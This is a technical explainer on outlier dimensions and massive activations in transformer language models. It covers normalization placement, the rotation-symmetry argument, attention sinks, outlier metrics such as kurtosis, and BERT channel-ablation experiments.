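# Outlier dimensions in transformers: whether normalization gains or optimizers cause them

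## Why no coordinate of the residual stream should be special

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). They keep a list of $d$ numbers for each token and revise it layer by layer to predict the next token. $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An outlier dimension is a coordinate, or position in this list, that holds far larger values than the others on most inputs, and its position stays the same from token to token.

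Engineers mostly know outliers as a nuisance, because a few huge values make it hard to store the rest with few bits. They are also a theoretical puzzle, because in the transformer's equations the 308th coordinate of the residual stream has no role that the 309th lacks. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) separates two questions that are easy to confuse: what the outliers are for, and why they line up with single coordinates. The alignment is surprising only to someone who knows the argument that it should not happen.

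### The stream and the layers around it

A transformer first looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding matrix. It then alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In an attention layer, three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map each token's vector to a shorter query, key and value. The layer takes the dot product of each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with those weights. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to length $d$. In a feed-forward layer, $W_{in}$ expands the vector, typically to $4d$ numbers, a simple function such as "replace negatives by zero" acts on each number separately, and $W_{out}$ maps the result back to length $d$.

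Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. In its terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the product of another matrix. $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_{in}$ read from the stream, and $W_O$, $W_{out}$ and the embedding write to it. At the end, the unembedding matrix reads the stream to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. The stream does no processing of its own, so no function acts on its entries one at a time, as the feed-forward function does on the $4d$ numbers inside its layer.

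### Normalization: two formulas and two places to put them

Sums of many layer outputs can grow or shrink out of control, so transformers rescale vectors as they go. The classic recipe comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*. Applied to a stream vector $x$, it reads

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{j} x_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

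LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of the vector's size), multiplies each channel by a learned gain $g_i$, and adds a learned bias $b_i$. The mean and standard deviation change with every token, but each channel's gain and bias are the same for all tokens. The gain is therefore an obvious candidate cause of anything that happens at a fixed channel.

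Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean subtraction:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j} x_j^2}.$$

Models with RMSNorm performed about as well as models with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster, and the LLaMA family uses RMSNorm. In both methods, the gains start at 1 and change during training. They are included because normalizing discards information, and a learned rescaling might restore some flexibility. This rescaling may not be needed much. In the experiments of *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019), removing gain and bias did no harm on six of eight datasets.

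Where the normalization sits turns out to matter more for outliers than which formula it uses. With $N$ for either one, and $F$ for an attention or feed-forward layer, the two arrangements are

$$\text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow N\big(x+F(x)\big),\qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x+F\big(N(x)\big).$$

The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 language model, are post-norm. GPT-2, LLaMA and most recent models are pre-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced the practical difference to the start of training, when a post-norm model has very large gradients near its output. Their post-norm translation model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of about 34 with a slow warm-up of the learning rate and 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models trained well without the warm-up. They need an extra normalization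 just before the unembedding, because each layer normalizes only the copy it reads and the stream itself remains a plain sum. In a post-norm model, the whole stream goes through $N$ after every layer.

### The rotation argument

Consider a pre-norm model whose normalization only divides by the RMS, with no mean subtraction or gains. Let $Q$ be any rotation of $d$-dimensional space (a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$). It changes a vector's coordinates but preserves all lengths and angles. We use $Q$ to build a second model from the first.

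1. Multiply every embedding vector by $Q$. Where the old stream started as $x$, the new one starts as $Qx$.
2. Normalize. A rotation keeps the vector's length, so the divisor is the same number as before, and $N(Qx)=Q\,N(x)$.
3. Replace every reader $W$ by $WQ^\top$. The layer now computes $WQ^\top Q\,N(x) = W\,N(x)$. Its queries, keys, values and feed-forward inputs match the old ones number for number, and so does everything the layer derives from them.
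4. Replace every writer $W$ by $QW$. If the old layer added $y$, the new one adds $Qy$, and since $Qx+Qy=Q(x+y)$ the new stream is still a rotated copy of the old.
5. At the end the unembedding, a reader like the others, undoes the rotation. Every token gets the score it had before.

The two models compute the same function, even though each coordinate of the second stream is a weighted sum of all the coordinates of the first. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this equivalence in *SliceGPT* and used it to shrink real models. They rotated the streams so that the least important directions lined up with the last coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of LLaMA-2 70B's parameters while preserving 99% of its zero-shot performance.

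The same rotation must be used throughout the network, because the additions in step 4 work only if the stream and the layer's output share the same axes. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) tested this on an untrained transformer with about a million parameters. A shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while a different random rotation for each matrix clearly changed them.

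Suppose the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and the model represents a feature, meaning some property of the text, as a random direction in the stream. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, so they average $1/d$, and each entry is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. The model that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2023 had $d=1280$, so a typical entry would be about 2.8% of the feature's length, and even the largest would usually be only about a tenth. Adding up many such features gives values whose distribution is close to a bell curve, with no coordinate standing out.

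A representation has a privileged basis when some feature of the model's design or training favours its coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper defines the term architecturally, as some aspect of the model encouraging features to align with the coordinate directions. The activations inside a feed-forward layer have a privileged basis. For example, replacing negatives by zero turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. But rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(1.41,\,0)$, which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating it back returns $(1,-1)$. The result depends on the axes, so training has a reason to use them. No such function acts on the residual stream, so the 2021 paper lists it as having no privileged basis. More recent work also uses the term statistically. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a privileged basis is a set of coordinate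 directions whose statistics differ systematically from those of other directions. The residual stream can have a privileged basis in this sense even if nothing in the architecture favours one, and outlier dimensions are an example.

### What can break the symmetry

The rotation argument shows that a model could use any axes equally well. To conclude that a trained model will favor none of them, we also need the random starting weights and the training rule to favor none. The usual starting weights meet this condition, since a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has the same distribution after a rotation. Plain gradient descent does too, because rotating a model also rotates its gradients, so the original and rotated models stay rotated copies of each other throughout training. Adam, the usual training rule, does not, since it gives each weight its own step size.

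The other candidates for making the axes matter are mean subtraction, gains, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, all of which the simplified argument left out.

Mean subtraction does break the symmetry, in a way that cannot produce an outlier. Subtracting the mean removes the component of $x$ along the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1 = (1,1,\dots,1)$, and a derivation in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this step commutes with a rotation only if $Q\mathbf 1=\pm\mathbf 1$. So there is a special direction, but it leans equally towards every coordinate, and rotations that keep it in place remain free to scramble everything else. Channel 308 and channel 309 still get identical treatment. A pre-norm model can also do the subtraction earlier, inside the writers, as Ashkboos and colleagues did when they converted LayerNorm models to RMSNorm. When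 Gong and colleagues used LayerNorm in their small transformer, the same rotation test moved its predictions only very slightly. (Their network was untrained, with gains presumably still at 1, so the test measures mean subtraction and says little about learned gains.)

Gains are different because they act on the axes directly. Suppose a two-channel model has gains $2$ and $1$, and the input is $(1,1)$, which already has RMS 1. The output is $(2,1)$. If we instead rotate the input by 45 degrees to $(1.41,\,0)$, apply the gains, and rotate back, the output is $(2,2)$. Elhage and colleagues' 2023 variant, single-scale RMSNorm, replaces the gains with one learned number for all channels, so it gives the same result in any rotated set of axes. The bias is also per-channel, but it is harmless here because a constant vector added to the stream rotates into another constant vector, which the architecture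 can store just as easily.

In finite-precision arithmetic, adding a small number to a very large one loses the small number's last digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein speculated that a model might therefore benefit from keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 by rotating a trained model with single-scale RMSNorm, matrix by matrix, as in the steps above. The original model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats. The rotated copies had a slightly higher loss on average, but the difference was much smaller than that between two models trained from different random starts. Rounding during training could still have had some effect, but the finished model did not depend on its axes.

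### Where the gain ends up

In a pre-norm model the gain hardly counts as part of the stream. A layer reads $W\,(g\odot n)$, where $n$ is the normalized copy and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. Scaling the $j$-th entry of $n$ by $g_j$ has the same effect as scaling the $j$-th column of $W$ by $g_j$, so

$$W\,(g\odot n) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,n,$$

and a new matrix $W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ does the work of both. The bias becomes a constant $Wb$ that the layer adds to its own. After this change the gains are gone, no output has changed, and the rotation argument applies in full. Compression methods do this routinely: *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models so that they run in 4-bit arithmetic, moves all rescaling into the neighbouring matrices first.

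The gains can be absorbed into the reader's weights in a finished model, but they are separate parameters during training. Write the effective weight as $v_{ij}=w_{ij}g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gain on channel $j$. The gradient with respect to $w_{ij}$ contains a factor $g_j$, and the resulting step in $w_{ij}$ is multiplied by $g_j$ again in $v_{ij}$. For the same gradient with respect to $v_{ij}$, plain gradient descent therefore moves a reader's effective weights four times as fast on a channel with gain 2 as on a channel with gain 1, even if the gains stay fixed. Learned gains can thus favour particular channels in a pre-norm model through training, but only an experiment can show how much this matters.

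In a post-norm model, the gain multiplies the stream itself, because the output of $N(x+F(x))$ goes both into the next layer and along the shortcut to the next addition. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, tried to remove the gains from BERT to make it easier to quantize. The next layer's matrix could absorb the gains, but the shortcut has no matrix, so they had to leave an explicit multiplication by $g$ there. Rotating the stream doesn't help either, because the rotated model would need a normalization that multiplies by $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q^\top$, which is in general a full matrix, and the architecture provides only one gain per channel.

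The effect also accumulates. Dividing by a common size leaves the ratios between channels unchanged, so if one channel's gain is twice the others', its ratio to them doubles at every normalization, apart from the mean subtraction and whatever the layers add. Ten normalizations would multiply that ratio by about a thousand. BERT's layers presumably counteract anything so extreme, but a large gain still directly enlarges a channel's value in the stream. Wei and colleagues found that channel 308 of their BERT stands out both in the gains and in the normalized output. In a GPT-style model, by contrast, the gains don't directly scale the stream. Much of the later disagreement over whether gains cause outliers comes from applying results from BERT to pre-norm models, or the reverse, as if the gain did the same thing in both.

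## What the outliers look like and how they are measured

Channel 308 of BERT-base is probably the best-documented outlier dimension. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, ran Wikipedia text through the model and plotted the output vectors of its 12 layers. Channel 308 had large values in most layers, and channel 381 had them in layers 7 to 10. Up to 95% of the tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier channels.

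Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, reached the same channels from a different problem. Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and in transformers this number is strangely high even for unrelated words. The cosine is a sum over channels,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so one can work out how much each channel contributes. In GPT-2's final layer, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine of 0.885, and a single channel supplied 76% of it. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one channel supplied more than 99%. The top channel of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, supplied only 3%. XLNet's channel 667 averages 180 in the final layer, while the other channels average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

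GPT-2 has two kinds of large values. An outlier dimension is a channel that is moderately large nearly everywhere, while a massive activation is a single enormous value at one token. A plot in *basic facts about language model internals*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that the outlier channels in GPT-2 small are the same across tokens and layers. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found this in GPT-2 Medium too, but the most extreme values were at the first token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 small, the norm of the first token's vector is more than ten times that of the others at most layers.

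### Massive activations and attention sinks

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the enormous single values "massive activations". They count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 values after each layer, and at most four qualify. These lie in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. In LLaMA2-70B, some values exceed 15,000.

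Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the jump to a single feed-forward layer and one fixed channel of its input. When the value in that channel is extreme enough, the layer's output approaches a quadratic function that mixes a few columns of $W_{out}$. Those columns already have the shape of a massive activation, so the output does too.

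The values also hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues found that the model needs these values, but only as constants, by overwriting the massive activations in one layer and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Replacing them with their averages left perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text at 5.47. Replacing them with zero made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%.

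The function of the outliers is related to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention although they carry little content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual explanation in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, makes the weights sum to 1, so when nothing in the text is relevant to a query, the weight collects on a token where it does little harm. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token receives 52% of all attention. The first token is the natural place for a sink because it is the only one that every later token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a GPT-2 model attend to each other freely, a sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

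Normalization connects massive activations to sinks. Suppose a token has 2,600 and 1,500 in two of its 4,096 channels and about 0.2 in the rest. Its RMS is about 47, so after division the two large entries are about 55 and 32, and the others are about 0.004. (Gains change these numbers somewhat.) Any token with this pattern gives the next attention layer nearly the same input and gets nearly the same key, so the layer can learn queries that match that key.

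Sun and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in every attention layer, so that the model had somewhere to put unneeded attention. Massive activations did not form, and perplexity matched the standard model's. Massive activations still formed when the extra key and value were fixed at zero instead of learned.

### Outlier dimensions without massive activations

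If outlier dimensions were a by-product of attention sinks, they should disappear along with them. Several kinds of evidence suggest that they don't.

Sun and colleagues compared outlier dimensions with the channels that have massive activations in two LLaMA2 models. Using a definition from Tim Dettmers's work on 8-bit inference, they counted a channel as an outlier dimension if its values exceed 6 in absolute value in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations.

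Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, examined four newer models: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They averaged each channel's absolute value over all tokens, layers and texts, then ranked the channels. All four models had a few fixed channels with persistently large values, which the paper calls residual sinks. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 also had attention sinks and massive activations. GPT-OSS has a learned sink built into its attention, so its real tokens show neither attention sinks nor massive activations, but it still has outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next has a learned gate that can scale attention down. Its attention sinks are weaker and no value in its residual stream exceeds 38.5, but channel 1572 is still larger than every other channel across tokens.

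These four models differ in much more than their attention, so comparing them isn't conclusive, but controlled experiments support the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the type of attention. Replacing softmax attention with linear attention (which has no weights that must sum to 1) lowered the largest value in the stream from about 6,000 to 510. This eliminated the massive activations but not the outlier dimensions. Kaul and colleagues changed softmax so that the weights may sum to less than 1. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46% to 4%, but outlier channels persisted.

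Outlier dimensions have been found without massive activations, but so far not the reverse, since none of the four models in Qiu and colleagues' comparison has massive activations alone. The two can also share a channel, although they used different ones in LLaMA2. In Qwen3-235B, channels 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, but channel 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens. An outlier dimension therefore differs from a massive activation in how many tokens have the large value, rather than in which channel has it.

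The table lists channel numbers from Kovaleva and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel, Sun and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues.

| Model | Channels | Where the large values are |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 308, 381 | most tokens |
| XLNet | 667 | average of 180 over tokens in the final layer |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | first token, first period or line break; up to about 2,600 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | first token only; up to about 1,300 |
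| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | first token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of"; up to about 7,100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1423, 1806 | above 1,000 at the first token; 1423 also large on most tokens |
| Qwen3-Next | 1572 | most tokens; nothing in the stream above 38.5 |

### Measures and their blind spots

The simplest measure is a fixed threshold. Elhage and colleagues counted a value as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6. In their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels had at least one such value in a typical layer. A threshold shows which channels are affected, but it depends on the overall scale of the stream, which is arbitrary in a pre-norm model. If the embeddings and everything the layers write were multiplied by ten, the normalized copies and the predictions would stay the same, but far more values would exceed 6. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos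 (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, note a related problem with Sun and colleagues' limit of 100, since smaller models show the same pattern at lower values.

A relative threshold avoids the scale problem. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ranked all the values in a layer over 50,000 text fragments and called a channel an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%. An outlier channel must therefore hold a top-1% value in at least half of the fragments, so at most 2% of channels can qualify. In the last layers of eight models, the method flagged between 4 (OPT-13b) and 38 (Qwen-14B) channels, out of 3,584 to 5,120. Pythia-12b, whose training checkpoints are public, had 36. Most of these channels were not outliers in earlier layers, so they differ somewhat from BERT's channel 308, which stands out through most of the model.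 Macocco and colleagues link them to predicting frequent words.

Kurtosis needs no threshold. Treat the $d$ entries of one token's vector as a sample, with mean $\mu$, and compute

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so it is very sensitive to a few large entries. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Some authors subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve. Elhage and colleagues averaged kurtosis over many tokens. They chose it because the entries should look like draws from a bell curve if features point in random directions. An average well above 3 therefore means that the axes are special. An average of 3 doesn't rule out special axes, because features that each had their own channel would also give 3 if their strengths followed a bell curve.

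In an example with 1,000 channels, 999 entries are random draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and one entry is 100.

1. The mean is about $100/1000=0.1$.
2. The squared deviations add up to about $99.9^2+999\times1.01\approx 10{,}989$, so the variance is about 10.99.
3. The outlier contributes $99.9^4/1000\approx 99{,}601$ to the average fourth power. The other entries together contribute about 3.
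4. The kurtosis is $99{,}604/10.99^2\approx 825$.

A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same but spreads the 100 over all the channels, at about $100/\sqrt{1000}\approx 3.2$ in each. Every entry is now roughly a draw from a normal distribution with variance 11, so the kurtosis is about 3. In Elhage and colleagues' real model, a random rotation also brought the kurtosis back to almost exactly 3. One direction still holds 91% of the rotated vector's squared length, so kurtosis detects a large component only when it lines up with a channel.

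Kurtosis also levels off as the outlier grows. With 1,000 channels it can't exceed about 998, so raising the outlier from 100 to 1,000 only raises the kurtosis from 825 to 996. The same outlier gives a higher kurtosis in a wider model, about 2,060 for an outlier of 100 among 4,096 channels.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also use a kurtosis, but of a different quantity. They first compute the root mean square $s_j$ of each channel $j$ over all $n$ tokens, and then compare channels:

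$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_{t,j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

The minimum is 1, when all channels are equally large, and the maximum is $d$, when one channel is far larger than the rest. The measure averages over tokens first, so a high score indicates that large values recur in the same channels. Per-token kurtosis can't show this, because it would be just as high if each token had its outlier in a different channel. However, one huge value at a single token can raise a channel's root mean square as much as moderate values across all tokens.

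He and colleagues' other measure is the max-to-median ratio, which is each token's largest absolute value divided by its median absolute value, averaged over tokens. It is close to what matters for quantization and has no upper limit, but it mixes two quantities, the maximum and the median. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the largest value at one layer peaked near step 20,000 and then fell, but the ratio kept rising to about 400 because the median was falling faster.

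To see how the measures differ, take four artificial streams, each with 1,000 tokens and 1,000 channels filled with standard-normal noise. The first is noise alone. The second has a value of 100 in the same channel at every token. The third has a single value of 3,000 at one token. The fourth is the second stream after one random rotation, the same for every token. The approximate results are:

| Stream | Values above 6 in size, per token | Per-token kurtosis, averaged | Kurtosis of channel RMS | Max-to-median ratio, averaged |
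|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise only | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 in one channel, every token | 1 | 825 | 827 | 150 |
| 3,000 in one channel, one token | 0.001 | 4 | 810 | 10 |
| the steady 100, rotated | 70 | 3 | 2.7 | 5 |

The kurtosis of channel RMS is nearly the same for an outlier dimension (827) and a massive activation (810), whereas averaged per-token kurtosis barely detects the massive activation. The fixed threshold does worst on the rotated stream, where it flags 70 values per token even though no channel is special.

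For these reasons, figures from two different papers are not comparable, even when both are called kurtosis. The figures also depend on which tokens and layers are measured. Kaul and colleagues compute kurtosis separately for every layer and position, McClendon and colleagues measure at the sink token, and Macocco and colleagues concentrate on the last layer.

The largest absolute value is also an unreliable measure. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, in its final layers, whereas Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B. The two studies may disagree because they sampled different tokens, since leaving out the first token changes the maximum completely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* also counts how many directions explain most of the variance in the residual stream. It finds one or two in the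 middle layers of the models with large values there, and hundreds in Llama-3-8B. Rotating the axes doesn't change this count, so it reveals a dominant direction, which kurtosis misses, but not whether that direction aligns with a channel, which kurtosis detects.

### When outliers appear, and in which channels

Outliers develop during training, usually early. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model with 512 channels and tracked its normalization parameters, where BERT's outliers are also visible. Some of these parameters began to drift from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss started to fall. By the end, channel 417 stood out in both the normalization parameters and the token vectors. Macocco and colleagues counted 1 outlier channel in the last layer of Pythia-12b at step 500, 7 at step 2,000, 22 at step 3,000 and 38 at step 4,000.

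Which channels carry the outliers depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues looked at three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They listed each version's three largest channels at the sink token, so these results concern massive activations.

| Pythia-410m run | Three largest channels at the sink token |
|---|---|
| default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
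| seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No channel appears twice. Two runs of their own 51-million-parameter model, which has 512 channels, shared one of three channels, number 399. This is a little surprising, because two random draws of three channels would overlap less than 2% of the time. But one pair of runs is too few to support a conclusion.

The positions of outlier dimensions also seem to vary between models, though the evidence is thinner. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two copies of BERT-base, published by Google and Hugging Face, have outliers in different channels and with different signs. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports that the positions depend on the starting weights and the training procedure, based partly on a RoBERTa model trained for that study. Conversely, matching positions suggest that two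 models are related. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in channel 2070, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that Mixtral started from Mistral's weights.

The largest channels mostly stay the same once they emerge in training. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that end up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel was 221, then 308, then 207, which kept the lead from about step 5,000. The top three were also the same across ten unrelated passages of text. Their dominance took much longer to develop. In Pythia-410m, the top three accounted for 55% of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000 and 99% by the end of training, as other large channels shrank, including the former fourth-largest, which collapsed. McClendon and colleagues could not find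 what determines which early leaders survive.

Last-layer outlier dimensions may settle more slowly. Macocco and colleagues found 38 in Pythia-12b at step 4,000, and only 11 of them were still outliers at the end of training. Of the 21 found at step 64,000, 18 lasted to the end. Even 11 of 38 is far more than chance would give, since 38 channels picked at random from 5,120 would on average include fewer than one of the 36 final outliers.

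If no channel has a special role, outliers should appear in different channels with different seeds, because chance events early in training must determine which ones. But chance could just as well have produced an outlier direction that involves all the channels a little, and the kurtosis would then have stayed near 3.

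## Learned gains as the cause

Outliers can form without learned per-channel gains, although these gains are an obvious possible cause of outliers that stay in one channel. The first papers on outlier dimensions, which studied BERT, found extreme gains in the same channels as the outliers and tended to treat the gains as the source. Later experiments removed the gains from GPT-style models before training, and outliers still formed.

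### Deleting two channels of BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues searched for outliers in BERT's parameters rather than in its token vectors. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm. For each of these they computed the mean and standard deviation of the gains, did the same for the biases, and flagged a channel if its gain and its bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the mean. A channel that met this three-sigma rule in at least half of the layers counted as an outlier dimension. BERT-base, with 768 channels and 12 layers, had two of them, the familiar 308 and 381. If gains and biases were independent draws from bell curves, chance would flag about 0.006 channels per layer, so luck can't explain two channels that recur through half the network. (The rule needed some bending. A third of the layers was enough for BERT-large, and two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained and improved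 version of BERT.)

BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word. Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias of every outlier channel to zero in all layers and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. As a control, they did the same to the same number of randomly chosen channels, 1,000 times.

| Model | Parameters set to zero | Original loss | Random channels zeroed | Outlier channels zeroed |
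|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Changing 48 of BERT-base's roughly 110 million parameters made the correct word about nine times less probable on average. In RoBERTa, the correct word became about 350 times less probable.

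These striking numbers provide little evidence about gains. LayerNorm computes $y_j = g_j n_j + b_j$ for channel $j$, where $n_j$ is the normalized value. The intervention sets $g_j$ and $b_j$ to zero, so $y_j$ is zero regardless of $n_j$, which removes the channel from the layer's output. The resulting damage shows that BERT depends on channel 308, but it would be the same if the channel had become large for a reason unrelated to its gain.

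Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT-base together with their biases, again 48 parameters, and the loss rose only to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases with their gains raised it to 3.42, well short of the 4.53 for channels 308 and 381. A large gain in one layer is thus not especially important. The damage comes from removing the same channel in many layers, since deleting the two channels in only the last two layers raised the loss to just 2.67.

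The model can also learn to do without these channels. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and then deleted both channels. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell by 27.9 points from 84.1. The score on STS-B, a test of rating how similar two sentences are, fell by 44.1 points from 88.8. When they deleted the channels before fine-tuning, the losses were 1.4 and 1.6 points. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) link outliers to how often tokens occur in the training text. They also repeated the experiment of deleting the channels after fine-tuning, using five fine-tuning runs. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4, while deleting random pairs of channels left it at 84.5.

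The recovery suggests that the outlier channels hold nothing irreplaceable, and that the damage comes from suddenly removing a value the other weights have adjusted to. The recovery isn't strong evidence for this, though, because even a randomly initialized BERT can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well from fine-tuning alone.

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested GPT-2. Because GPT-2 is pre-norm, each layer ends with the feed-forward output rather than a LayerNorm, so instead of zeroing gains, they zeroed the weights that write to a channel. Deleting the most damaging channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but deleting six channels together multiplied the perplexity by more than 300. GPT-2 therefore depends heavily on a few channels, even though no gain acts on its residual stream.

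### Other parameters in the same channels

In BERT-base, other parameters besides the gains stand out at channels 308 and 381. Kovaleva and colleagues list both channels as outliers in the feed-forward output weights, which write to the residual stream. They also list channel 308 as an outlier in the biases of the feed-forward and attention outputs. Because the output weights correlate with the outliers too, a correlation between gains and outliers isn't enough to identify the gains as the cause.

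One result favours the LayerNorm parameters. In preliminary experiments, zeroing the same positions in the embeddings and linear layers made no significant difference, while zeroing them in the final LayerNorms greatly damaged the model. This makes sense in a post-norm model. If a feed-forward layer adds nothing to channel 308, the shortcut still carries the old value forward, and the next LayerNorm multiplies it by a large gain and adds a large bias. The LayerNorm parameters therefore seem to maintain BERT's outliers, but this result doesn't explain how the outliers began.

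*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* proposes that the outliers originate instead in the position embeddings, the learned vectors that BERT and RoBERTa add to each token's embedding to mark its position in the text. In the version of BERT-base that the paper examines, channel 557 holds the smallest entry in 96.6% of all token vectors and in the position vector for the first position. In RoBERTa, channel 588 holds the largest entry in every token vector and in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth position onward. The same channels also stand out in the LayerNorm parameters. BERT's channel 557 has the largest gain in the attention LayerNorms of the first three layers, and RoBERTa's channel 588 has one of the two largest biases in every layer.

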